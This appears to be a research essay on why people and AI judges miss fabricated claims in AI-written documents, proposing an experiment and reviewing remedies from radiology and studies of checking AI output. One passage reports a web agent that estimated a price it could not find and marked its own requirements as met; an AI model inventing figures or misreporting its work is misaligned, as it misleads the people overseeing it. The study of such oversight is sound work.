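The people who only read the claims get used to the model's confident style without learning whether the claims are accurate. If they miss the fabrication as often as the people who verified 15 claims, familiarity with the text is enough to explain the effect.

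Including an obvious error reproduces the design of the radiology experiments. For example, the third claim might say the chain has 610 stores when the report says 61. Satisfaction of search predicts that participants who find this error will catch the fabricated 18% figure less often than people who checked 15 claims and found them accurate. Manzey's results predict that they will catch it more often.

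In all these groups, the software makes participants open the source before they can give a verdict. If people who have verified 15 accurate claims still miss the fabrication more often, they can't have stopped too soon, so hypothesis (b) is the likely explanation. The software shouldn't make them copy out the figure they find, because writing 11% next to 18% would reveal the error.

Testing hypothesis (c), that checkers stop before they reach the error, requires a second set of groups whose members can skip sources and submit the brief whenever they like. They should lose part of a bonus if they miss an error, so that stopping early can cost them money. Fewer of them will reach the fabrication after 15 claims than after five, even if accurate claims don't encourage stopping. For example, if 3% of people quit after each task for reasons unrelated to accuracy, 86% will get past the fifth and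 only 63% past the fifteenth. Accurate claims encourage stopping only if people quit more often while verifying them than during the unrelated lookups.

### What to record

The software should record whether each participant opened the source for claim 14 and how long they spent on it. Many won't open it if it's optional. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), participants using a version of the interface that showed how uncertain the model was clicked on links for 12% of correct AI answers and 20% of incorrect ones.

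Checking time is harder to interpret. In Manzey's first experiment, students who caught the false diagnosis spent longer on each gauge than they had during earlier faults, while students who missed it did not. The extra time could have helped them see the contradiction, or they could have slowed down because they had already seen it.

Each participant should then accept or flag the claim, say why, and rate her confidence. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) separately scores whether people notice that an argument contains an error and whether they point to the right step. Similarly, a participant should count as catching the fabrication only if she flags claim 14 and gives the mismatch as her reason, so that flagging it on a hunch doesn't count as a success.

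Right after the verdict, the software should display the question "What figure did the annual report give?", as Manzey and colleagues did with their gauges. A participant who accepted the claim of 18% but remembers that the report gave 11% recognised the mismatch and dismissed it. One who opened the report but can't remember the figure, or thinks it was 18%, probably never noticed the mismatch.

### Lower sensitivity or greater reluctance

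Suppose 60% of people who verify no accurate claims catch the fabrication, compared with 50% of those who verify 15. The second group might be worse at telling false claims from accurate ones, or might want stronger evidence before flagging anything. Misses alone can't distinguish between these explanations. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* describes an automated mine detector with two settings that were equally good at telling scenes with mines from scenes without them. One setting missed 11 of 50 mines and raised six false alarms in 50 scenes without a mine, while the other missed five and raised 12.

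The experiment therefore needs false alarms as well. Some participants in each group should get a version of the brief in which claim 14 gives the correct 11%, much as Berbaum's readers saw each X-ray with and without a nodule. Sensitivity is then

d′ = z(share who flag the false version) − z(share who flag the accurate version)

where z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a bell curve. For example, z(60%) is 0.25, z(50%) is 0 and z(10%) is −1.28. The criterion is −z(share who flag the accurate version).

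| Group | Flag the false 18% | Flag the accurate 11% | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No verified claims | 60% | 10% | 1.53 | 1.28 |
| 15 verified, if sensitivity falls | 50% | 10% | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| 15 verified, if reluctance rises | 50% | 6% | 1.53 | 1.53 |

Radiology researchers already make this distinction. Adamo and colleagues explain that satisfaction of search is called Type I if readers find fewer abnormalities but raise the same number of false alarms, and Type II if both numbers fall. The same measures work for AI answers. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists a study that applied them to a difficult quiz in which a chatbot mixed hallucinated answers with correct ones.

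### Ways to get a misleading result

Where people can stop freely, the main analysis should count everyone assigned to a group, including those who drop out. Counting only those who reached the fabrication can make detection look better than it is. Suppose half of all checkers are careful, catch 80% of errors and never quit. The other half catch 40%, and half of them quit during the first 15 claims. Suppose also that nobody's detection rate changes as they verify claims. People who start with claim 14 catch the error 60% of the time, but those who reach it after 15 claims catch it 67% of the time, because half of the careless checkers have quit. Becker's correction deals with a similar bias in image search.

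Each person should check one brief with at most one fabrication, apart from the obvious error in the group that gets one. Giving each person many briefs would be cheaper, but participants would learn how common errors are. Manzey's students became more careful after a single mistake. Studies with repeated trials also tend to have high error rates. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), 30% of the AI answers that people checked were wrong. At that rate, 15 answers in a row would all be correct only 0.5% of the time. Even the more reliable system in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* made four mistakes in its first 40 classifications.

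The instructions should not say that the brief contains an error. Someone who knows that exactly one claim is false has good reason to grow more alert with each accurate one, which could hide a drop in detection. *Confirmation bias* (2025) used more neutral wording: its participants were told only that the model was usually but not always correct. Manzey and colleagues told everyone to expect five half-hour blocks, so that nobody could guess when the session was about to end.

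Finally, a planted error can be too easy to reject without the source. Zubeldia and colleagues had Claude judge which of their planted citation errors a reader who knew the field could spot without opening the cited paper. Claude picked 14 of the 45 errors in machine learning papers and 4 of the 45 in astrophysics papers. Three AI reviewers that could not open the cited papers still caught 47% of the citation errors in machine learning and 17% in astrophysics. An experiment with such errors would partly measure what checkers already know.

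To avoid this, the experimenters could show claim 14 to a separate group without any source. If these people doubt the 18% more than the 11%, the fabrication is too obvious. The experiment would also be better with several fabrications that language models have really produced, one per participant, so that the result doesn't depend on a single number.

### How many people it would take

Each participant gives only one verdict on claim 14, so the groups have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two detection rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

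n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

A study needs about 385 people per group to detect a fall from 60% to 50%, and about 1,530 to detect a fall to 55%. With only 22 people per group, as in Manzey's experiment, researchers would detect the fall to 50% about one time in ten. Hollingworth and colleagues calculated that 40 people would be enough for their forest scenes, but each volunteer searched dozens of scenes and served as their own comparison.

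These numbers cover only people who see the false version. To tell whether a fall to 50% comes from lower sensitivity or greater reluctance to flag claims, the experimenters would have to distinguish a false-alarm rate of 10% from one of 6%, which takes about 720 people in each group who see the accurate version. They could save money by also counting false alarms on the claims checked after claim 14, but people who have just caught a fabrication may judge those claims differently.

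Hollingworth's volunteers received $8 for about 40 minutes, so a 48-minute session at the same rate would cost $9.60 per person. The groups with zero, five and 15 verified claims would cost about $11,000 in total with 385 people each, or $44,000 with 1,530 each. The experimenters should name the comparison between zero and 15 as the main test in advance, because six groups allow many comparisons and some would look significant by chance.

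### The same experiment with AI checkers

An AI checker can repeat the experiment thousands of times, each in a new session with no memory of the last. It doesn't get tired, but long inputs can still affect it, so the unrelated lookups are still necessary.

The order of the accurate claims should also vary, in case one of them affects the verdict on the next. *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (Li and Ding, 2026) describes a set of orderings called a Williams square, in which every item appears equally often in each position and directly follows every other item equally often. With such orderings, no single claim would always come just before the fabrication.

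Li and Ding also found an effect that runs against hypothesis (b). They had three AI models accept or reject the same 30 research proposals in 200 sessions, each time in a new random order. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals that came right after a rejection and 66.6% of those that came right after an acceptance. All three models were less likely to accept a proposal right after accepting another, even when the researchers adjusted for proposal quality. But a judge of research proposals may try to limit the share it accepts, whereas a fact-checker has no reason to limit how many claims it finds accurate. The models also had no source that could settle whether a proposal deserved acceptance.

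## Checklists and search strategies tested in image reading

The oldest remedy for satisfaction of search is a fixed search order. In the 1960s the radiologist Tuddenham, one of the first to describe the effect, proposed that radiologists search a film in a set sequence, such as left to right, instead of letting their eyes roam. According to Adamo and colleagues, he also suggested that trainees practise with an automatic scanning device. A fixed order acts on the first of the four steps to catching an error (reach, compare, recognise, report). An analyst can easily do the same by starting at claim 1 and working down the page. But readers of chest X-rays had already looked at most of the lesions they missed, which limits how much a better search order can help.

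### Speaking aloud and ticking boxes

The first encouraging result came by accident, in *Role of faulty decision making in the satisfaction of search effect* (Berbaum, Franken and colleagues, 2000), which tested whether readers fail to recognise a second abnormality or recognise it and decide against reporting it. Twenty observers said aloud what they were looking at while they read 58 chest X-rays, each with and without an added nodule. When they spoke aloud, the nodule no longer lowered the area under the ROC curve for the other abnormalities. A smaller effect appeared when the researchers counted abnormalities that a reader missed in only one of the two versions, and most of those misses were failures of recognition.

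The researchers thought that talking had made people search more deliberately. The study had no silent group, so the evidence that talking helps comes from a comparison with earlier experiments. The analyst could do something similar by saying aloud what the annual report gives for each claim. This would affect comparing as well as recognising, since she would have to open the report to say "11%".

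The readers who talked may have improvised a checklist. *Can a Checklist Reduce SOS Errors in Chest Radiography?* (Berbaum, Franken and colleagues, 2006) tested this idea by having 20 radiologists use a written checklist on 57 X-rays. Again the nodule had no detectable effect on how well they found the other abnormalities. But their average area under the curve was 0.68, compared with 0.75 for the readers who had talked. A checklist that removes the nodule's effect is of little use if readers do worse overall, and the researchers advised against it. The two groups read the same X-rays in separate studies, so other differences between the readers could explain some of the drop.

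AuntMinnie's *A checklist* reports that 18 of the 20 radiologists found the checklist tedious and time-consuming. Half said they would consider using one in their work. These radiologists were less accurate than the others (0.64 versus 0.71) and showed more satisfaction of search. The researchers suspected that the checklist disrupted each radiologist's usual search.

Readers also had to turn away from the image to consult the list. Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues (2016) avoided this by using a spoken checklist in *The influence of a vocalized checklist on detection of multiple abnormalities*. Twenty radiologists read 64 chest images with and without an added nodule. The nodule made them much more reluctant to report other abnormalities, just as it had without a checklist in the 2015 experiment by Berbaum and colleagues. This failure makes sense because a list of places to look affects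 whether readers look at an abnormality, and the problem in 2015 was whether they reported it.

(The review by Adamo and colleagues states that checklists "did affect" these errors. The sentence appears to lack a "not", since neither original trial supports using a checklist.)

### Where checklists helped

Medical students, who have no established search routine for a checklist to disrupt, benefited more from using one. Kok, Abed and Robben (2017), in *Does the Use of a Checklist Help Medical Students*, gave 40 students a short lecture and then 18 chest X-rays to read within an hour. A randomly chosen half had a checklist of anatomical regions, common pitfalls and often-missed diagnoses. On the 13 images with several abnormalities, students with the checklist found 50.1% of the abnormalities and those without it found 41.9%, a difference of about three abnormalities per student.

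There was no significant difference on images with one abnormality or none, but the test had only five such images. The experimenters also didn't remove any abnormality to see whether students would then find the others in the same image more often. The result therefore shows that a checklist can help beginners find more abnormalities, but not that it reduces satisfaction of search.

Nartker, Alaoui-Soce and Wolfe (2020), in *Visual search errors are persistent in a laboratory analog*, tested three remedies for a different problem, missing an "incidental finding" that a radiologist should report even though she is looking for something else. Volunteers memorised three particular pictures, such as one specific mug, and three categories, such as animals, then searched displays of everyday objects for any of the six. The category items stood in for incidental findings, and the volunteers missed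 about 30% of them.

| Remedy | Category items missed |
|---|---|
| A reminder every tenth display, with one object boxed | 30% |
| Separate answers for pictures and categories | 35% |
| A yes or no for each of the six targets | 18% |

The reminders failed even though people almost never misjudged a boxed object, so they knew what they were looking for and could recognise it. When they had to answer separately by category, they spent only about a second on that answer, so few of them searched again. Only the full checklist helped, and it took about 8.5 seconds and at least seven clicks per display.

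The prevalence effect may explain some of the improvement, because category items appeared in 18% of displays in the checklist experiment but only 10% in the earlier experiments that Nartker and colleagues used for comparison. A slight satisfaction-of-search effect also remained with the checklist. People missed 1.3% of the memorised pictures when a display contained one and 4.5% when it contained two.

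This kind of checklist affects more than whether a reader reaches each item, because nobody can finish without giving a verdict on every one. It suits claims better than X-rays. The grocery brief has 20 claims, but a chest X-ray has so many possible incidental findings that, as Nartker and colleagues remark, clinicians would rebel against having to answer for each.

The closest match to checking AI output comes from radiotherapy, where physicists check treatment plans generated by software. In *Development and validation of a checklist*, eight physicists caught 27 of 40 errors (68%) without a customised checklist and 35 of 40 (88%) with one. They always worked without the list first, so practice may have helped. Among 14 trainees, split into two groups that worked in parallel, detection was 53% without the list and 70% with it, but the difference was not statistically significant.

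### Marking a target or taking it away

Software can also mark abnormalities for readers. Berbaum, Caldwell and colleagues (2007), in *Does Computer-Aided Diagnosis for Lung Tumors Change Satisfaction of Search*, simulated perfect software that marked every added nodule and nothing else. The 16 readers reported more nodules than readers in an earlier experiment without prompts (49 against 43). Their detection of the other abnormalities, measured by area under the curve, still fell from 0.68 to 0.65 when a nodule was present, a drop not significantly different from that in the earlier experiment. The readers also seemed to require stronger evidence before reporting anything (p = 0.052), which the researchers interpreted as a possible sign that the readers had searched less.

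We should not expect much else from these prompts, because they affect whether readers reach the nodule, and finding the nodule causes the problem. Adamo and colleagues cite a possible exception, *Multiple diagnostic task performance in CT examination of the chest* (Schartz, Berbaum and colleagues, 2013), which used 51 CT examinations.

According to the review, radiologists made more of these errors on contrast images, in which an injected dye makes possible abnormalities stand out, than on plain films. Franken's group, which ran the study, speculated that the bright areas drew attention away from abnormalities elsewhere. Software that highlights suspicious claims is the counterpart of both techniques. If it highlights three claims in the grocery brief but not the 18%, the analyst may trust that figure more than she would have without any highlighting. People similarly trusted headlines without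 a "FALSE" stamp more when other headlines had one.

The opposite approach is to hide a target once someone has found it. This reduced misses in Cain and Mitroff's experiment. In a later experiment, Cain and colleagues ended the search when someone found the first target, then showed the same display a few trials later without that target. People found the remaining target as often as they found targets in ordinary single-target displays.

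In effect, this splits a search for two targets into separate searches for each, so the reader has to search twice. Adamo and colleagues suggest research on blocking out abnormalities that a radiologist has already marked. Under the resource-depletion account, removing a found target mainly helps people recognise the next one.

This remedy takes almost no effort in a document. The analyst corrects the founding year and reads on without the error in front of her. But the correction also removes her best reason to distrust the rest of the brief. An early mistake made Manzey's students more careful, so a checker should probably keep a record of the errors she has removed.

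### Making people look at everything

Two studies from 2025 tried to stop people from skipping parts of an image. Diaz, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting segmented images in a rapid serial visual presentation stream*, had students look for the character Waldo in crowded cartoon scenes. Students saw either the whole scene for 2.4 seconds or 16 pieces of it, shown one after another in the middle of the screen for 0.15 seconds each. The total viewing time was the same, and nobody could stop early.

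When searching scenes in pieces, 44 students found Waldo 65% of the time, up from 50% with whole scenes. They also reported seeing him in 16.5% of scenes where he was absent, up from 10.5%. Their sensitivity (d′) rose from 1.05 to 1.40, so the improvement didn't come just from guessing "yes" more often. Results were weaker in a repeat with 49 students, where hits rose from 68% to 78% but false alarms doubled from 6.5% to 13%.

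Waldo was present in half the scenes, which makes the method look better than it would if he were rare. If he were in only 1% of them and the rates from the first of these experiments held, the method would add about 1.6 finds and 60 false alarms per 1,000 scenes. Diaz and colleagues have not tested rare targets. They point out that the pieces made students more willing to say "yes", which might offset the reluctance that people develop when targets are rare.

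The benefit seems to come from saving eye movements. When each piece appeared in its own place on the screen and students had to move their eyes to find it, they did worse than with whole scenes. When they got a short pause to move their eyes before each piece, they found Waldo about as often as when the pieces appeared in the middle of the screen. Saving eye movements doesn't matter to someone who spends three minutes on a claim, but software that shows one claim at a time can still prevent the analyst from skipping any.

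Li, Wolfe and Hulleman (2025), in *Errors in visual search*, left the image whole and drew a yellow box around every item in it. Twenty students searched for a T among Ls on a noisy background, and saw each display once with boxes and once without. The boxes reduced misses only for the faintest Ts. Eye tracking showed that students who missed a faint T without boxes had mostly never looked at it. The boxes led them to look at it, and the remaining misses were mostly failures to recognise it. The boxes did not slow students significantly in this experiment, but in another they slowed the search for more visible Ts.

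The same researchers had earlier tried a window that moved across the display in a spiral, much like Tuddenham's scanning device, but it did not improve performance. Showing people where the items are apparently helps more than making them follow a set route.

Software can mark every claim in a brief, including one in a subordinate clause, whereas nobody can box every place in a mammogram where a tumour might be. We expect marking to help most with such inconspicuous claims, but only by getting the reader to look at them. The reader would still have to check a marked figure such as "18%" against the annual report.

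### Eleven days of practice

Training could help people recognise the targets they look at. In *Satisfaction of Search Can Be Ameliorated by Perceptual Learning*, Park, Branch and Hegdé (2022) taught 15 volunteers to spot objects camouflaged against one kind of texture, such as foliage. Training took about 11 days and 1,700 images, with feedback after each image. Before and after training, the volunteers searched scenes that could contain an obvious target, a faint one or both.

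| | Faint target found when alone | Both targets found when both present |
|---|---|---|
| Trained texture, before | 68% | 54% |
| Trained texture, after | 87% | 86% |
| Untrained texture, before | 64% | 53% |
| Untrained texture, after | 66% | 54% |

The comparison doesn't support the researchers' view that the gap between the two columns is satisfaction of search, or their conclusion that training removed it for the trained texture. A volunteer who found the faint target but missed the obvious one counted as a failure in the right-hand column, so there would be a gap even if neither target affected the other. Before training, finding the obvious target 80% of the time would have produced the whole gap (0.8 × 68% = 54%), and untrained people in pilot tests found it about 75% of the time. The gap may have disappeared after training because volunteers stopped missing the obvious target.

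However, the left-hand column is sound. Training raised detection of faint targets from 68% to 87%, but only for the texture people had practised on. In a further experiment with eight people, a second texture with random feedback produced no improvement. Park and colleagues doubt that the results extend to radiologists, who have years of practice and still show satisfaction of search.

The equivalent training for checking claims would be practice on briefs with known errors. If its benefits are as specific as they were in image reading, an analyst who practises on annual reports may get no better at checking legal citations. She also has less to gain from training than an image reader does, because she can already tell 18% from 11%.

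### When a majority misses more than one person

None of these remedies changes how often people expect to find something. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) tried to change that expectation in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, where people labeled images of white blood cells as cancerous ("blast" cells) or not. Companies buy such labels to train AI systems, and usually collect several per image and take a majority vote.

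Voting fails when the voters share a bias. In an experiment with 57 students, those who worked through blocks with 10% blast cells missed 51.1% of them. Suppose each person independently catches a blast cell with probability p. A majority of three catches it if all three do or exactly two do, which has probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

A majority vote detects less than a single person does whenever p, each person's chance of detection, is below one half. With p = 0.489, three voters miss 51.6% and seven miss about 52%. The harm is slight here because p is close to one half, but it grows quickly as p falls. A majority of seven would miss 87% if each person missed 70%, but only 13% if each missed 30%. In the students' data, misses rose with the number of votes at 10% prevalence but fell at 25% and 50%.

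Three colleagues who each check the grocery brief and vote on every claim would face the same problem. Flagging every claim that at least one of them objects to would avoid it, but would also cause more false alarms.

### Feedback with half positives

The field experiment took place on DiagnosUs, an app where people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. A third of the images had known answers, and the 290 participants learned after each of these whether they had been right. The other two-thirds were the actual labelling task. They came with no feedback, and 20% of them showed blast cells. Among the images with feedback, blast cells made up 20% for some participants and 50% for others. Half of each group answered yes or no, and the rest gave a probability.

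With 20% positives in the feedback, participants missed about 35–40% of the blast cells in the real work and wrongly flagged 10–15% of the healthy cells. With 50% positives, misses fell and false alarms rose, bringing the two rates much closer together. The real work was identical in both conditions, so easier images don't explain the change. The feedback alone may not explain it either, because participants in the 50% condition saw more blast cells overall (30% of all images instead of 20%).

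This remedy acts on recognising and reporting by lowering the amount of evidence people require before they say "blast". The number of false alarms it adds depends on how common blasts are. Among 100 cells with 20 blasts, cutting the miss rate by ten percentage points catches two more blasts, while raising the false-alarm rate by ten points flags eight more healthy cells.

Epping and colleagues got a better trade by correcting the answers afterwards. They took the participants' probabilities and adjusted them with the formula

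ln(f / (1 − f)) = α ln(p / (1 − p)) + β

where p is the stated probability and f the corrected one. They chose α and β to fit the images with known answers. A positive β raises every probability, and α stretches or compresses the differences between them. The researchers made this correction for each participant, averaged nine people's corrected probabilities, and then corrected the average in the same way.

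| Labels, with 20% positives in the feedback | Blast cells missed |
|---|---|
| One person's answers | 35–40% |
| One person's corrected probabilities | about 60% |
| Majority of nine yes-or-no answers | 28% |
| Average of nine corrected probabilities | about 55% |
| The same average, corrected again | about 9% |

Correcting individuals made the misses worse, but the group's average still contained useful information. In one example, about three-quarters of the cells with an average between 29% and 43% were blasts, although averages below 50% counted as "not blast". The final correction moved many of these cells above 50%, and false alarms stayed at around 3%. AI models trained on the various labels largely reproduced the labels' errors. For example, a model trained on the yes-or-no majorities missed 24% of blast cells.

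Each part of this could be adapted to claim checking. A bank could mix claims with known answers into the analyst's work, make half of them false, and tell her at once whether she was right. At the app's ratio, a 20-claim brief would need ten extra claims, which would take half an hour at three minutes each, and someone would have to make sure that none of the planted errors reached the loan file. The bank could also ask several checkers for probabilities and correct the average, but it would need enough claims with known answers to fit the correction.

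There would be more false alarms than with the cell images, because at 5% prevalence there are 19 accurate claims for every false one. They would also be easier to correct. If the analyst wrongly flags the store count, a second look at the annual report would reveal the mistake in a few minutes, whereas nobody can look up whether a cell is cancerous.

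## Checking procedures tested on AI output

Remedies from image reading offer little guidance on how to present a claim alongside its evidence. Researchers have tried several procedures on AI output. These change which parts of the output the checker reviews, the evidence she sees, how the output looks, or how many errors she expects.

### Listing the facts first

Hospitals use AI software to turn recorded consultations into clinical notes, and often use a second AI system to judge the notes. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested such judges on 293 notes with one fact removed and 202 with something added or altered. Each flawed note had a clean version for comparison.

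Eight of the judges read the whole note and gave one verdict. They were good at spotting added or altered content but performed close to chance when a fact was missing. Two other methods listed the facts in the transcript, then looked for each one in the note. One used separate software steps and flagged a note if any fact graded as critical was absent. The other put the same procedure into a single prompt and let the model reason.

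| Method | Scores a note with a missing fact below its clean version | Scores a note with added or altered content below its clean version | Notes with a missing fact flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best whole-note judge | 63% | 94% | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Fact list, separate steps | 80% | 66% | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Fact list, single prompt | 67% | 98% | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Guessing would give 50% in the first two columns. The single prompt gave most notes full marks, which produced many ties. Ties count as half, and this lowers its first figure.

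Adding a list accounts for only about 6 points of the 22-point improvement. On a subset of the notes, an ordinary whole-note judge scored 57% on the first measure. It scored 63% when the researchers put a list of facts in its prompt but still asked for one overall score. Software that had to mark every fact on a similar list "present" or "absent" scored 79%. Volunteers searching for everyday objects also missed fewer of them when they had to answer yes or no for each target.

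Averaging the answers loses much of this information. Clean notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average and notes with an omission contained 92.9%, because one missing fact among about 38 barely changes the total. At the same false-alarm rate of 2.1%, flagging notes whose average fell below a cut-off caught 7.6% of omissions, while flagging notes missing any critical fact caught 20.6%. The grocery brief has the same problem, since a 95% accuracy score sounds acceptable.

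However, the separate-step method was much worse than a whole-note judge at spotting additions, such as an embedded fabrication. Its list came from the transcript, so it never included invented facts. To catch the 18%, the analyst needs a list of the claims in the brief. A second list, drawn from the annual report, could show that the brief leaves out a pending lawsuit, the kind of deletion that pooled AI reviewers failed to catch.

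### Telling an AI checker what to compare

Changing the prompt is an easier remedy. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 machine-learning manuscripts and had two AI models review them. The models caught 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review, and 22.2% when the prompt also told them to compare numbers in the abstract with the results and tables, and descriptions of figures with the figures.

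Both models are now old, and the checker built on GPT-5 caught 60% of the errors planted in other papers. The doubling is therefore more interesting than the rates, but it is reported without a false-alarm rate. Fox and colleagues give an example of why that matters. When they asked a judge to check short clinical texts for completeness as well as accuracy, the share of texts with errors that it flagged rose from 88% to 97%, but the share of sound texts that it flagged also rose, from 53% to 73%, and it was no better at telling the two apart.

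Alharbi's result probably doesn't come entirely from the model flagging more problems, because a review counted as catching an error only if it identified both the place and the problem. Flagging more would seldom be enough to meet that standard. Even so, 78% of the errors remained. The instruction named the right comparisons but, unlike the fact-by-fact method, didn't make the model report the result of each one.

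### Search results beside the answer

The obvious way to help people check a claim is to put evidence next to it. In an experiment reported in *Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 560 people each rated nine AI answers to general questions from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). Three answers were accurate, three contained a minor fabrication and three contained a major one. Some participants saw only the answers, some also saw three Google results, and others had to run a search themselves and upload a screenshot of it.

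Without search results, people rated accurate answers 3.98 on average and answers with a minor fabrication 3.66, a gap of 0.32. The gap grew to 0.62 when people were given search results and 0.74 when they searched for themselves. Being given results lowered people's ratings of false answers. Searching for themselves did the same and also raised their ratings of accurate ones. The search results were equally good in both cases, so Nahar and colleagues suspect that people discount evidence an AI system offers for its own answer.

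About 91% of the searches contained a correct answer, yet people who had seen the results rated minor fabrications about 3.4, above the middle of the scale. Having the evidence on screen didn't ensure that they compared it with the answer closely enough to reject a false answer. They also had far more reason for suspicion than an analyst whose briefs are mostly accurate, because two-thirds of the answers were false.

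### Passages or an AI's explanation

Often the checker already has the right document and only has to find the relevant part. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of helping people do this. They had 162 people judge 15 pieces of information that an AI system had supposedly extracted from articles about endangered animals, such as the location of a study or its main finding. About 30% were wrong. One group had the whole article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third had an AI-written statement about the answer.

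Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but acceptance did. Because the share of wrong answers is known, the two figures together give a rough estimate of how many errors each group caught. If A is the share of all answers that people accepted and C the share they judged correctly, the share of wrong answers they accepted is

(A − C + 0.3) / 0.6

| | Whole article | Three paragraphs | AI statement |
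|---|---|---|---|
| Average time for a correct verdict | 46 s | 33 s | 25 s |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Answers judged correctly | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Wrong answers caught (estimate) | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Accurate answers rejected (estimate) | 9% | 16% | 2% |

People with the AI statement missed most of the errors and did well overall only because they accepted nearly all the accurate answers. If 5% of the answers had been wrong, as in the grocery brief, and these rates had stayed the same, people with the AI statement would have been right 95% of the time, compared with 90% for people with the whole article. A bank that scored its checkers by overall accuracy would then choose the AI statement, even though checkers who use it miss the most fabrications.

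This was a harsh test of AI help. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but they had prompted the model to justify the answer. Sometimes it explained why the answer was wrong instead. An AI system that looked for contradictions might help more. Still, many products offer this kind of supporting explanation, and the analyst would do better to ask for the passage from the annual report. However, when the answer was a list or a summary, people with the whole article were more accurate than those with AI statements. They may also have been more accurate than those with passages, but that difference was not significant.

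### A clearer display of the agent's work

An AI agent that browses the web leaves a long record of its steps, which few people want to read. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company, on how to present that record.

In the first study, people used an existing display that listed every step with summaries in between. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated one, which is much like inventing the 18%. Only three people noticed, and none of them got the right answer.

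The second study compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. People recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with different questions, which may explain some of the difference. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable.

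For the third study, the researchers built an interface around the requirements list. It marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, and linked it to the evidence. Twelve new people judged four outputs with this interface and four with the old one. Half the outputs were wrong.

People took 230 seconds to recognise a wrong output with the new interface and 271 with the old one. Accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%, a gain of two correct judgments out of 48. The reported averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong outputs with each interface, and that accuracy rose because they rejected two correct outputs with the old interface and none with the new one. When they missed an error, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the old one.

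Twelve people are too few to rule out a useful gain in accuracy. Confidence may have risen because the researchers prepared the marks by hand from the agent's own account of its work, so a requirement got a green tick even if the agent had wrongly reported meeting it. The analyst could have the same trouble with a brief that arrives with "verified" beside every claim. A list of claims helps her keep track, but no claim should be marked as verified before she checks it.

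### Highlighting or removing doubtful claims

Software can also estimate which claims are doubtful and alter the text accordingly. Do and Geyer (2025), in *Hide or Highlight*, gave 148 IBM employees AI-written biographies in which an average of 43% of the facts were wrong. After each biography, participants judged whether a statement about the person was correct, and could open the Wikipedia page to check.

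Participants were right 78% of the time with the plain biography, and also when the accurate parts were highlighted. They were right 66% of the time when the false parts were highlighted, 86% when those parts were removed, and 90% when vaguer wording replaced them. Only the differences between highlighting the false parts and removing them or making them vaguer were statistically significant, so the study doesn't establish that highlighting false parts is worse than doing nothing.

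The success of removal depended on human annotators having labelled every fact, and the analyst won't have those labels. Because of them, the edited biographies contained no known errors, so a participant could accept whatever was still in the text, reject whatever was missing, and be right nearly every time. Real software might remove three doubtful claims from the grocery brief and leave the 18% figure. Participants also trusted the AI more when it had removed or blurred the false parts (3.9 out of 5, versus 3.2 for the plain version), which would make a remaining fabrication more dangerous.

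Vaguer wording is useful after the check. If the analyst can't find a source for online sales, she can change the sentence to say that the chain sells some of its groceries online, provided she can confirm that much.

### Warning people about errors

None of these methods gives the checker an expected number of errors. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested whether a warning makes people less willing to follow bad advice. Participants classified images of made-up tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more common, an easy task for most people. A supposed AI system recommended an answer for 60 samples and was wrong on ten, all with the same mixture of colours.

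| Warning | Wrong on the misadvised samples, with the warning | Wrong on the misadvised samples, without it |
|---|---|---|
| "20% of the recommendations made by the AI are wrong" | 13% | 29% |
| AI can be biased and make mistakes | 17% | about 30% |
| The same general warning, repeated with new people | 32% | 35% |

In the first experiment, a third group was told that 80% of the recommendations were correct, which is the same information. They misclassified 20% of the samples on which the AI's advice was wrong, which was not clearly different from the error rate in either of the other groups. The general warning worked in the second experiment but made no significant difference in the third while the AI was giving advice. In that third experiment, people who classified the samples without AI help got only 4% wrong, so even the warned group did far worse than they would have by ignoring the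 AI.

Results from the first experiment also hint that confirming accurate claims lowers detection (hypothesis b). People who were told nothing about the AI's accuracy followed its bad advice more often on the last five samples where it was wrong than on the first five, while people who had read that 20% of its recommendations were wrong did not. Sound advice on the other samples may have made the uninformed group less careful. But the AI repeated the same mistake each time, so they may have learned its rule, and in the third experiment the error rate also rose among people who had been warned.

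A warning takes almost no effort to add, but these results don't justify relying on one. If the bank states an error rate, the rate should be measured. Lijo's AI reviewer stopped checking when its prompt gave a rate that was too low.

### Remedies without a direct trial

Four other remedies follow from the theory or from image reading, but no published trial appears to have tested them on people checking AI-written claims.

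A bank could measure how many false claims its analysts catch by planting test errors. The nearest evidence comes from the blood-cell labelling app, where feedback with more positive cases reduced misses but increased false alarms.

Setting the number of claims to check in advance guards against early stopping, as in hypothesis (c), because the analyst has already committed to continuing after a run of accurate claims. It won't make her check each claim more carefully.

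Checking claims in random order, which spot checks need anyway, could also help in a full check. Lapses would still happen, but they wouldn't always fall on the last few claims in the text. If two people use different orders, the claims one person checks while tired will usually be ones the other checks while fresh.

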